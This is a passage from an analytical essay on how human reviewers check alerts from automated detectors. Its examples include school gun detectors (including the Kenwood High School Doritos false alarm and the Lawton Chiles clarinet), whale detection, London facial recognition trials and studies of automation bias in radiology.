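Take the fallible reviewer from the earlier gun example, who confirms 90 per cent of true alerts and 5 per cent of false ones. Suppose that a second reviewer is equally good and makes mistakes independently. If the police go only when both confirm, a true alert gets through with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, and a false one with a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. If one confirmation is enough, the figures are 99 per cent and 9.75 per cent. With the lower threshold and the same costs as before, a day looks like this:

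| Rule | False alarms reaching police | True events missed | Total cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 50 | 19 | about 431,000 |
| Both must confirm | about 3 | about 27 | about 546,000 |
| Either may confirm | about 98 | about 11 | about 318,000 |

When a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the second reviewer should check the alerts that the first one rejected, even though that means checking about 960 of the day's 1,090 alerts. Checking only the confirmations would take her about an hour, but it would leave the organisation worse off than with one reviewer. For traffic fines, missing a driver who is using a phone does less harm, and a wrong fine penalises an innocent driver, so it makes more sense for the second reviewer to check the confirmations, as in Queensland.

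Two reviewers won't make mistakes independently. A blurred frame that looks like a gun to one may well look like a gun to the other, so the gain from a second reviewer will be smaller than the table shows.

An "unsure" button can help if pressing it leads to a further check, such as asking a colleague or waiting for the whale's next blow. Otherwise the organisation needs a rule for doubtful cases. With the weights given to each kind of error in the gun example, police should go whenever the chance of a gun is above 4.8 per cent. A reviewer who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an object is a gun should therefore confirm the alert, even though she believes the object is probably harmless. Few people would guess that from a button marked "confirm". ZeroEyes's label, "dispatch", describes the decision more accurately.

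### Boxes, scores and the machine's answer

A box around a suspected object saves the reviewer time, but it can draw her attention away from the rest of the picture. Kneusel and Mozer (2016), in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, review the evidence, much of it from radiology, where software marks possible tumours on scans. In a 1993 experiment by Krupinski and colleagues, circles on chest X-rays helped doctors judge the circled area but made them worse at finding tumours elsewhere. Alberdi and colleagues found in 2004 that a mark in the wrong place led to twice as many missed targets as no mark. This matters less if the reviewer only has to judge the boxed object, but it could matter a great deal if the box is around an umbrella and she misses the rifle held by the boy beside it.

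Kneusel and Mozer suggest grading the highlighting by the detector's confidence. In their first experiment, 25 people had 15 seconds to find ten 2s among 100 handwritten digits. A simulated detector made each digit darker the more likely it was to be a 2. Even when the detector was weak, people typically found eight of the ten in 10.7 seconds, compared with 11.4 seconds without highlighting. Kneusel and Mozer advise caution about this result because they tried several comparisons on the same data. They report that graded highlighting worked better than boxes across seven experiments, some with natural images. The drawback is that the software alters the picture. If it gives a real gun a low score and fades it, the reviewer will find the gun harder to see.

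Showing the score may also help. Kneusel and Mozer cite work in which radiologists made better judgements when they could ask the software how suspicious a spot was than when they had ordinary marks. But a reviewer may mistake the score for the chance that the gun is real, so showing her that chance, estimated from past alerts, would be better.

Another option is to hide the machine's answer until the reviewer has made her own judgement. In a 2004 study by Zheng and colleagues, radiologists performed worse when the machine's marks appeared together with the scan, but marks shown after a first reading had little effect. Hiding the answer adds time for a second look, and it works less well in an alert queue, because the reviewer knows that the detector has flagged everything she sees. An organisation could mix in unflagged clips so that she can't assume this, but she would then have more to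 review.

### A central desk or the responder's own screen

Zitterbart and colleagues intended the 2013 whale detector, which had no reviewers on land, as a "bell-ringer" for an observer on the ship. The observer could replay the recording at once and, unlike a reviewer on land, could also look out to sea. This arrangement needs an observer on watch on every ship, day and night. A central desk needs fewer people, because a flock of birds rarely sets off false alerts on all the ships at once. But the desk depends on a working connection, and a confirmed alert still has to get back to the ship. In San Francisco, the ferry operator at first had trouble connecting its onboard monitor to the new system, and captains received the alerts by voice instead, according to Inside Climate News.

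Without a separate reviewer, the responder has to check alerts while doing another job. Graded alarms can make this easier. *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (Kline, Katole and colleagues, 2025) describes a screen designed for pilots who film animals such as zebras and need to back off before the herd runs. The software estimates the share of animals with their heads up, a sign that they are on guard. As this share nears a threshold, an indicator silently turns yellow. Above the threshold, it turns red and chimes once. If the share stays above it for more than ten seconds, a prompt starts to flash.

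The pilot can adjust the threshold, which is sensible because herds that are used to people tolerate a closer approach. But a pilot tired of the chime can also set it so high that the warning comes too late. The authors tested the system only on recordings of seven missions. In the four in which animals fled, it detected signs of alarm an average of 51 seconds beforehand. The authors assumed that a pilot would react within five seconds, so the test doesn't show how real pilots would respond to the warnings.

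### When a few seconds are enough

A 15-second limit suits whale blows because nearly everything the reviewer needs is in the clip. The plume appears and fades within seconds, and a former whale spotter can recognize it, so she would learn little from watching the clip for another five minutes. If she is unsure, she may soon see another blow. A wrong confirmation also causes little disruption, because at long range the captain usually needs to change course only slightly.

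The clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School was much harder to judge, because the student's costume made sense only to someone who knew about the dress-up day. School staff knew, but a reviewer who has to send an alert within seconds has no time to phone them. A longer look at the image might also have helped, as it did for the police dispatchers.

Extra time helps a reviewer when she can use it to get information she lacks, for example from another camera or from someone at the scene. Western Australia's adjudicators could not have learned what a driver knew by studying a seatbelt photo for longer.

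When an alert shows a possible gun, people could die while the reviewer waits for that information. A school could instead have the reviewer send the alert at once, marked as unconfirmed, while a colleague phones the front office. If the office explains the costume, the school can tell the police before they enter the building.

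## What happens after the reviewer decides

A verdict has no effect until it reaches the people who could act on the alert. Getting it to them is easy when the reviewer sees the alert before anyone else, as at ZeroEyes and WhaleSpotter. If she rejects the alert, nobody else receives it, so there is no response to call off.

Other organisations send the alert to the reviewer and a wider group at the same time, so that people near the scene have more time to respond. If the reviewer rejects the alert, everyone who received it, directly or from someone else, has to see the rejection before acting and understand that it is final. At a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, in October 2025, three officials cancelled a false gun alert within about two minutes, but armed police still came.

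### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County Public Schools uses Omnilert's gun detector. Its *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains who does what after an alert. Trained staff in the district's Department of School Safety look at the image and either validate or cancel the alert. If they validate it, they notify the county police. If they cancel it, nobody is supposed to do anything more. Principals and other administrators also get the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

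This description leaves out an earlier check. The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* reports that Omnilert's own monitoring team reviewed the Kenwood image first, verified it because it closely resembled a gun being held, and forwarded it to the district within seconds. Five people in the school system and ten in the police department received the alert, according to a report by the state's Inspector General for Education that the Banner describes.

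The alert concerned Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was waiting outside the school with friends after football practice on 20 October. The district gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The district's executive director of school safety, its school safety manager and the police department's safe schools facilitator review the alert and cancel it |
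| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Officers pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. All they found was a Doritos bag.

The district knew the alert was false 11 minutes before the principal made her report and 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. One of the three officials who cancelled the alert worked with the police, so someone on the police side knew too. But the officers who drove to the school were responding to a phone call, and by then the image that the three officials had rejected was being reported as a person with a weapon.

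The principal's report would have done little good even if the gun had been real, because she made it 13 minutes after the alert and the safety office would have called the police long before that.

The Inspector General's report gives an ordinary explanation for how the principal missed the cancellation. She opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, paused it and enlarged the picture. The report says that someone zooming in on a phone screen like this could overlook the text message cancelling the alert. The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and spoken to police, who told her that officers had cleared the school grounds.

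### Who may call the police

Even the district was unsure of its own rule. Its spokesperson first told The Baltimore Banner that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the school resource officer. Three days after the incident, she said administrators are expected to work directly with central office security staff. The press office had days to check the rule and still got it wrong, so it is hard to expect a principal to apply it correctly at seven in the evening.

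Training might have helped. Investigators heard that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but couldn't verify this because the district provided no attendance logs. They found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given no individual training.

The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said that the program "did what it was supposed to do", according to GovTech's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*. That fairly describes the software, which sent an alert for people to check, and the safety office, which checked it correctly, but it doesn't cover what happened after 7:06. WMAR-2 News reports that the Inspector General found the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved, which could create dangerous situations. The safety office can cancel an alert in Omnilert's software,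 but this doesn't stop a police call that someone has made by phone.

The Inspector General recommended that the district:

- review how many people receive alerts
- have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format
- train executive staff and police on the protocol twice a year.

The district said it would adopt the recommendations and that it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November. It had already promised reminders at its annual safety training. According to The Baltimore Banner, administrators with a concern are now to contact the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools, and the police are to remind school resource officers of the after-hours procedure.

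Most of these changes depend on people remembering a rule under stress. Shortening the list of recipients would work even if people forgot their training, because someone who never gets an alert can't act on it. But the recommendation is only to review the number of recipients, so the list could stay as long as it was.

The Inspector General also found no racial bias in the software. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that race played a part. He asks whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the students had been white. The finding about the software doesn't resolve that question, because the software had no part in her decision to make the report.

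The Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) describes a two-year statewide study, required by a 2025 law, of how schools can detect weapons and report them rapidly to the police. The published reports will omit details about individual schools and school systems, so parents won't be able to use them to compare districts' procedures.

### What the students allege

In November 2026, Allen and the three friends who were with him sued the school board, the principal, the police and Omnilert, among others. No court has ruled on their claims. Their complaint, summarised in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, matches the main points of the district's timeline and adds some detail. The plaintiffs allege that the alert had a confidence rating of 90 per cent and that an automated cancellation went to all the original recipients. More than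 ten minutes later, the principal allegedly opened the original alert, took a screenshot and sent it to the school resource officer. The resource officer forwarded it to the police, who dispatched officers at 7:21.

According to the complaint, officers handcuffed all four students and had not seen the cancellation (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*). The students also claim that the officers had the picture but did not review it before drawing their guns (WMAR-2 News, *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*).

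If the complaint is right about the screenshot, it helps explain how a cancelled alert could reach the resource officer and the precinct. A screenshot shows the alert as it looked when someone copied it, so neither could have learned from the picture alone that the safety office had rejected it.

The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says that the principal "overrides the cancellation", which suggests that she knew about it, but she told investigators she hadn't noticed it. The district needs a better way to deliver cancellations if she missed this one, or a clearer rule about who decides if she saw it and disagreed. A record of when each recipient opened the cancellation would show whether she saw it.

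The suit also cites the Inspector General's finding that fewer than 1 per cent of the district's thousands of alerts required a call to the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports this as 99 per cent of alerts being false positives, which isn't quite the same, since an alert for a police officer's drawn gun is correct but doesn't require a call. Still, the detector's precision is probably very low, and a rating of 90 per cent clearly doesn't mean a 90 per cent chance of a gun.

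Engel puts false positives in the county at 12 a day. The Inspector General counted 9,500 cameras, so each would raise a false alert about once every two years. The central office would deal with false alerts every day, while the principal of one school would see far fewer and might take each one more seriously.

The district's timeline, the complaint and Omnilert all place the alert's cancellation before the police search, while CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* places it after. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that safety staff cancelled the alert within about two minutes. In 2025 the company said its involvement ended once its system showed the event as resolved. After the students sued, it said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". That is the right standard, but if the principal could still open and copy the alert ten minutes later, Omnilert's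 software did not enforce it.

### A clarinet that passed review

In December 2025, police searched for a rifle at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Florida and found a clarinet. ZeroEyes holds each alert until its analysts confirm it, and they confirmed this one. The lockdown and police search followed, as they should after a confirmed alert, and nobody missed a cancellation. Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, writes that the extra human layer "apparently failed".

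ZeroEyes disagrees, because it would rather send police in response to an object held like a rifle than not send them. On that view, the analyst followed company policy correctly, and the lockdown was an acceptable consequence. The school's principal also treated the students' behavior as the cause, and asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon on campus.

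The police dispatchers could correct the mistake because they had the image and could reach the officer at the school. If the Kenwood complaint is right, the police there had the image too, but nobody used it to stop the officers.

The safety office at Kenwood had reached the right verdict by 7:06, so a better reviewer would not have changed what happened after that. At Lawton Chiles, nobody had a reason to cancel anything until the dispatchers had doubts, so a better system for cancellations could have helped only from then on.

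Both kinds of failure add to the number of false alarms that reach the police. In the earlier gun example, the reviewer wrongly confirms 5 per cent of 1,000 false alerts a day, which sends police to 50 of them. She rejects the other 950, but if 1 per cent of those bring the police anyway, that adds nine or ten more. A much better reviewer, who wrongly confirms only 0.5 per cent, would cause 5 false alarms a day, and the hand-off would cause about 10. If an organisation improves its reviewers this much without fixing the hand-off, most of its remaining false alarms will come from alerts the reviewers rejected.

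A principal who calls the police after the reviewer rejects an alert might catch a real gun that the reviewer missed, but the call is worthwhile only if she knows something the reviewer didn't. In the example, the reviewer rejects 9 real alerts a day along with 950 false ones. Police who responded to a rejected alert at random would therefore find a gun less than 1 per cent of the time, well below the 4.8 per cent at which sending them is worthwhile. A principal who has watched the same video usually won't know more than the reviewer, unless she can also see the student from her window.

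### Repairing the hand-off

The most thorough remedy is to hold the alert until a reviewer has confirmed it. The principal at Kenwood would then never have received it. When the gun is real, people in the building would learn about it one or two minutes later, if the review takes as long as it did at Kenwood. People could die because of that delay, since the Antioch shooter fired ten shots in 17 seconds. But holding the alert wouldn't delay the police, because under the district's procedure they come only after the safety office has validated it. And if principals get alerts only for awareness, the district isn't relying on them to act before the review is finished.

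A faster review would reduce the delay, but ZeroEyes' *Amos P. Godby High School First in Nation* (2026) gives a best case of 3 to 5 seconds, which leaves no time to ask anyone about an object such as a clarinet. A held alert also needs a time limit in case no reviewer answers. A three-minute limit would have given the officials at Kenwood enough time to cancel the alert, but a one-minute limit might have released it before they did.

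If the alert goes out early, the cancellation should go to the same people by the same channel. Omnilert says this happened at Kenwood, but it wasn't enough, because the alert had been passed on by phone, outside Omnilert's system. A better cancellation would also change the original alert, so that anyone who opened the link saw "cancelled" across the picture. The safety office could also log each cancellation with police dispatch. A dispatcher who heard about a gun at Kenwood at 7:17 could then have seen that officials had cancelled an alert there at 7:06.

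None of this delays the response when the reviewer confirms a real gun. But if she rejects a real one, the cancellation also calls off anyone who might have caught her mistake. The length of the delay then depends on when someone sees the gun or hears a shot.

Requiring people to acknowledge a cancellation would show the safety office who hadn't seen it. At Kenwood, the office would have had about ten minutes to phone the principal before she made her report. The requirement should apply only to cancellations. If staff had to acknowledge a real alert before it went to the police, each tap would delay it by a few seconds, and a phone left in a drawer could delay it by minutes.

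Acknowledgements also take up staff time, and people who tap "OK" many times a day may stop reading what they acknowledge. Suppose the district has 12 false alerts a day and each goes to 12 people besides the three who review it. That gives about 53,000 chances a year for someone to act on a cancelled alert. If one in 50,000 leads to a call to the police, the district will have an incident like Kenwood about once a year. With two extra recipients instead of 12, it would have one about every six years.

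If one named person had the authority to call the police about an alert, staff who disagreed about it could settle the matter by phoning that person. The call might add 30 seconds to the response to a real gun, and could add much more if nobody answers. The Kenwood principal said that she had tried to contact safety staff, so the person in charge needs a deputy, and the rule has to cover what to do when neither answers. The person in charge also needs a direct line to police dispatch to recall officers.

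This rule should cover only what people learn from an alert. A teacher who sees a gun herself should raise the alarm at once, without asking the central office. One school in Seminole County, the district that includes Lawton Chiles, is testing a wearable panic button for such emergencies. Staff press it three times for medical help and eight times to lock down the school, according to WUSF's *Seminole County school tests wearable panic button for campus emergencies* (2026). The principal says "seconds matter", but he also values the eight presses because they make it unlikely that a bumped badge will cause a lockdown. Eight presses probably take two or three seconds, which seems a reasonable delay.

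Finally, responders should know how sure the reviewer is. In the worked example with the lower threshold, the reviewer confirms 81 real alerts and 50 false ones a day, so almost four in ten alerts that reach the police are wrong. An officer who hears only that there is a person with a weapon will reasonably assume a much smaller risk of a mistake. ZeroEyes says its analysts can tell police when a weapon looks like an airsoft or BB gun, which can de-escalate the response. They could also tell police when the object may not be a gun. At Lawton Chiles, they could have reported a "long object held like a rifle, could be an instrument", which would have fitted the company's own explanation of why it sent the alert.

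Adding those words takes a few seconds. The larger risk is that the gun is real but the reviewer sounds doubtful, so officers drive more slowly or approach less carefully. Police could reduce that risk by sending the same number of officers at the same speed however certain the reviewer is, and having them look at the picture on the way.

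## Why reviewers make mistakes

A reviewer acts as a second detector. She confirms an alert if the object in it looks enough like the target, so she has her own sensitivity and false positive rate. In the running example, at the lower threshold, she receives 90 true alerts and 1,000 false ones a day. Suppose she is slightly better than the fallible reviewer used so far, and confirms 95 per cent of the true alerts and 5 per cent of the false ones. About 86 true alerts and 50 false ones then reach the police, which raises precision from 8 to about 63 per cent.

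If she confirms 20 per cent of the false alerts instead, 200 of them get through and precision falls to about 30 per cent. This can happen even if she is careful. The 5 per cent might come from a test with ordinary corridor pictures, whereas the false alerts she reviews are all pictures that looked enough like a gun to trigger the detector. If 160 of the 1,000 false alerts look so much like guns that she confirms nearly all of them, and she confirms 5 per cent of the other 840, about 200 get through.

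The human check therefore helps only to the extent that the reviewer's errors are independent of the detector's. The same limit applies to adding a second reviewer. Requiring both reviewers to confirm each detection would cut the false alarms from 200 to 40 if their errors were independent, but only to about 162 if the 160 look-alikes fool them both.

### When the same picture fools both

Pathologists in a recent trial often misdiagnosed the same cases as the AI model they were using. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) compares pathologists' diagnoses with and without the model's help in 5,264 cases. Without help, they were wrong about 17 per cent of the time. The model was wrong in 120 cases, and in at least 81 of those (68 per cent), the pathologist had also been wrong without its help.

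When the pathologists used the model, they gave the same wrong answer as the model in 93 of the 120 cases, but they had abandoned a correct diagnosis in only 12 of those 93. Counting how often people agree with a wrong model therefore overstates how often it misleads them. Overall, the model did far more good than harm, as pathologists using it corrected 477 diagnoses and abandoned 32 correct ones.

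Facial recognition is especially prone to errors that the software and the reviewer share, because the software searches a database for the person who most resembles the suspect. If it picks the wrong person, an officer who compares the two pictures will usually see a resemblance. In January 2026, Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, for a burglary 100 miles from his home after software matched his face to video of the burglar. He told the media that the man in the video looked about ten years younger, according to Biometric Update's *London testing facial recognition app for police as another false match surfaces*. The force denies that the arrest was unlawful and says the software supplied intelligence but did not determine the arrest, which would mean that a person had the chance to catch the error and missed it.

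A government assessment found that police were using a 2020 version of the software that, at some settings, wrongly matches Black and Asian faces more often than white ones. If officers also find those faces harder to tell apart, they will be less likely to catch these false matches.

### Forty-two matches in London

London's Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition ten times between 2016 and 2019. Cameras compared passers-by with a watchlist, and officers, mostly in a control room, decided whether each match was credible before colleagues stopped anyone. Fussey and Murray watched the last six tests from beginning to end and describe them in a University of Essex study, *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019).

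Officers reviewed 42 matches. They rejected 16 and accepted 26, but lost four of the accepted people in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 were the wrong person and 8 were the right one. Nobody checked the 16 rejected matches. If the officers were right to reject all of them, they had accepted 14 of 30 false matches, or 47 per cent. If they wrongly rejected anyone, the share was higher.

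The officers accepted each of the first seven matches, sometimes immediately, and six were wrong. They first rejected a match almost midway through the third deployment. From then on they rejected 16 of 35 matches, and 7 of the 15 people they stopped had been correctly identified. The officers may have learned to doubt the software, though the sites and watchlists also changed.

Fussey and Murray also describe a "presumption to intervene". Officially, officers judged each match on the balance of probability, so it had to be more likely right than wrong. But in the last deployment, when officers in the van disagreed about a match, they sent colleagues to stop the person anyway, and this became their policy for disagreements. Their judgements were correct in 8 of 22 stops, well below the official standard.

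A higher threshold might have filtered out many of the false matches before they reached reviewers. The software gave each match a similarity score and raised an alert at 0.55 or above. In the first three deployments for which Fussey and Murray list scores, a threshold of 0.60 would have prevented all four wrong stops, but also one of the five correct ones. In the last deployment, it would still have allowed a wrong stop at 0.60 and would have prevented a correct one at 0.56.

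More caution could also have led officers to miss correct matches. In Soho, one officer left the van to stop someone while colleagues were starting to conclude that the age difference ruled out a match, but the match was correct. In Romford, officers in the van rejected a match, but a team on the street stopped the person anyway, and that match was also correct.

The stops exposed the 14 errors because officers checked evidence that the software hadn't used. They asked for an identity document or used a mobile fingerprint scanner, and someone who merely looks like a suspect has different fingerprints. Checking separate evidence is a good way to catch shared errors, but here police did so only after stopping an innocent person.

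The Met now reports far fewer false alerts. Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) cites Met figures for the year to September 2025, when the cameras scanned more than 3 million faces and raised 10 false alerts. The Met says that officers judged all 10 to be incorrect and that no false alert has ever led to an arrest. Officers may not have rejected all 10 on the screen, however. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* gives a slightly different count of eight false identifications, and says police checked the person in four of those cases.

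Four out of eight is about the same share as in the earlier trials. The improvement therefore seems to come from better detection rather than from officers getting better at spotting false matches, though eight cases are too few to be sure.

The Met has also changed where some of the review takes place by fixing 15 cameras to street furniture in Croydon, south London, which officers can monitor remotely, according to Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon*. Shaun Thompson, whom the Met's system had wrongly identified, and the campaign group Big Brother Watch challenged the force's use of facial recognition, but the High Court ruled in April 2026 that it was lawful.

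### Accepting the machine's answer

Some of the officers' early acceptances look like automation bias, but nobody knows what they would have decided if they had seen the same two pictures without an alert. Researchers can study that kind of question in an experiment by showing people the same image with and without the machine's answer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of automation bias. People overlook problems that a system fails to flag, and they follow the system's incorrect advice. A reviewer who sees only alerts is exposed to the second form. She may accept an incorrect alert because she doesn't notice signs of the error or because she thinks the system is more accurate than she is.

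Much of the evidence comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

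In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used commercial software instead of invented suggestions. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans, reading every scan with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the software had marked something harmless. The three least experienced readers were certain that these spots were harmless in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 with them. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 readings both with and without the marks.

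The same novices also found every real aneurysm when they used the software, compared with 69 per cent without it. Taking the software away would have prevented some false alarms but caused some misses.

The machine's answer helps reviewers only if it is right often enough. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that correct AI output raised people's accuracy in reading medical images by 13.4 percentage points, while wrong output lowered it by 4.8 points, or 9.6 among students. At those rates, the software helps overall unless it is wrong more than about three-quarters of the time. In the running example, 92 per cent of the detector's alerts are wrong, so a reviewer who followed it as readily as these participants did would lose about 3 points of accuracy on average.

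Time pressure may make reviewers' errors larger without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or 7 per cent, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25 per cent. The rate was the same under time pressure, but the estimates were further from the truth. These figures are descriptive and come from a reduced sample. The 7 per cent also understates the effect of wrong advice, because the advice was right in many of the 560 assessments.

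Some reviewers act on detections they don't believe. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they doubted, because of the possible legal consequences. Training them to look more carefully wouldn't change that. Their employer would have to assure them that it will back a well-reasoned rejection, even one that later turns out to be wrong.

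Experience seems to protect reviewers from mistakes, although Kim and colleagues had only three readers at each level of experience. Changing the stated source of the advice doesn't seem to help. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label.

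Some evidence suggests that second readers catch a machine's errors more easily than a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first reading when it came from an AI rather than a person. They may find the AI's mistakes more obvious or be less reluctant to contradict it. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader, at 80.8 per cent compared with 85.0 per cent, because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold. The second readers also dismissed a few of its correct findings.

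### Too many false alarms

A reviewer whose alerts are nearly all false may start to reject them too readily or respond to them more slowly, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. Because the effect depends on precision, it can get worse as the target becomes rarer. In a simulated drone task by Dixon and Wickens, operators responded to alerts more slowly and less accurately when the system raised many false ones. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) cites this result. It also cites Madhavan and colleagues, who found that people lose trust in an aid that makes mistakes on easy targets, even if it does perfectly on hard ones.

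Telling people how many false alarms to expect might reduce their mistakes. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested this with 70 people recruited at a Canadian university, who searched sonar images of the seafloor for mines. A detector drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. Each person reviewed two blocks of 100 images with the detector's help, and half the images in each block contained a mine.

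| Setting | False alarms | Detector misses | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low false alarm rate | 6 of 50 images without a mine | 11 of 50 images with a mine | about 87% |
| High false alarm rate | 12 of 50 images without a mine | 5 of 50 images with a mine | about 79% |

The detector classified 83 per cent of the images correctly at both settings. Before each block, the researchers told half the participants the false alarm rate and explained that the setting also affected how many mines the detector would find. The other half had to work this out for themselves.

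The uninformed group became more willing to report a mine when the detector raised more false alarms, so they seem to have been influenced by it. This is the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. The informed group's willingness hardly changed between the two settings, and they trusted the detector more. But neither the information nor the detector made people better at telling mines from rocks. They got 84 per cent of the images right without the detector once they had practised, and 81 or 82 per cent with it.

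The experiment does not show how people behave when alerts are almost always false. Even the worse setting had a precision of 79 per cent, about ten times that of the gun detector in the running example. Participants who ignored its alerts would usually have been wrong to do so, whereas a reviewer who rejects every alert from the gun detector will be right 92 per cent of the time.

Telling people after each decision whether they were right has a larger effect, but only if the machine is good. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) had 80 students sort faulty products from intact ones by the length of bars on a screen. Half the products were faulty. After a round on their own, the students did 200 trials with an automated aid that was either better or worse than they were. Half the students got feedback after every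 decision. Performance was measured as d′, which is zero for guessing and rises as people get better at telling faulty products from intact ones. The percentages below are converted from d′, assuming both kinds of error were equally common.

| | d′ | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 1.79 | about 81% |
| Good aid alone | 2.6 | about 90% |
| Students with good aid, no feedback | 2.00 | about 84% |
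| Students with good aid and feedback | 2.48 | about 89% |
| Poor aid alone | 1.05 | about 70% |
| Students with poor aid, no feedback | 1.60 | about 79% |
| Students with poor aid and feedback | 1.61 | about 79% |

Without feedback, the students gained little from the good aid, although they would have scored 90 per cent by always following it. They followed the poor aid often enough to do worse than they had without an aid, and feedback did not prevent this.

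According to a common theory, people use a machine when they trust it more than themselves. The students rated their confidence in their own decisions at 3.5 out of 5 and their trust in the good aid at 3.4, although the aid was clearly better than they were. Those who trusted the aid more after training were more likely to follow its advice to let a product pass. Their self-confidence did not predict how they used the aid, and feedback did not change their trust. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat the machine as a teammate, so they give some weight to even bad advice and feel they should contribute something themselves when the advice is good.

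Researchers in a laboratory can easily give reviewers feedback after every decision because they know the answers. In a deployed system, a reviewer who confirms a gun alert may hear from the police what they found. If she rejects an alert, she usually hears nothing, so she gets little warning that she has started to reject too many.

### When almost nothing is real

People searching for rare targets tend to stop looking too soon, according to research that Smith and colleagues review. This matters most when the reviewer searches a whole scene. When the detector has already drawn a box around the object, rarity can still cause misses by making the reviewer demand more evidence before she confirms the detection.

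Signal detection theory, the standard model of such judgements, treats the evidence in a picture as a number that tends to be higher for guns than for harmless objects. The two ranges overlap, so a reviewer who confirms every alert above some cut-off will make mistakes. Her ability to tell guns from harmless objects is measured by d′, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. If the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width for both, a reviewer who confirms 95 per cent of true alerts and 5 per cent of false ones has a d′ of about 3.3. Lowering her cut-off would make her confirm more alerts of both kinds without changing her d′.

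Because false alerts outnumber true ones by 11 to 1, a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should confirm an alert only if a gun is at least 11 times as likely as a harmless object to produce the picture she sees. But if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the earlier example, she should confirm the alert even if a gun is only about half as likely as a harmless object to produce that picture.

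| Cut-off | True alerts rejected | False alerts confirmed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviewer | about 4.5 | 50 | about 55 |
| Fewest errors | about 16 | about 9 | about 25 |
| Lowest cost | about 3 | about 71 | about 74 |

The reviewer who tries to be right as often as possible makes less than half as many errors, but rejects more than three times as many detections of real guns. A manager who judges reviewers by the percentage of verdicts they get right would reward her for this.

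The detector makes the problem less severe, because in the running example one alert in 12 shows a gun, compared with one clip in 10,000. Some queues are much worse. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that rail police in London scanned more than 500,000 faces, which led to one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. An officer on that duty gets almost no practice in judging matches.

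Seeded test alerts could help by making targets seem more common. If an organisation added 100 artificial guns to the day's queue, the reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible would lower her cut-off and reject about 11 of the 90 real guns instead of 16. The extra reviews would take her about 50 minutes. These figures come from the model, not a trial, and assume that she can't tell the artificial guns from real ones. Telling her how much worse a miss is than a false alarm requires no extra reviews and, if she acts on it perfectly, would reduce the number of real guns she rejects to about 3.

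### Tired reviewers

Smith and colleagues kept 36 trained US military personnel awake for about 24 hours and had them search sonar images for threats on the seafloor. Each did four sessions, at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., around half past midnight and 7 a.m. the next day. A detector circled possible targets, and the operators accepted or rejected each circle and rated their confidence in every object they reported. They worked without the detector in one of the first two sessions.

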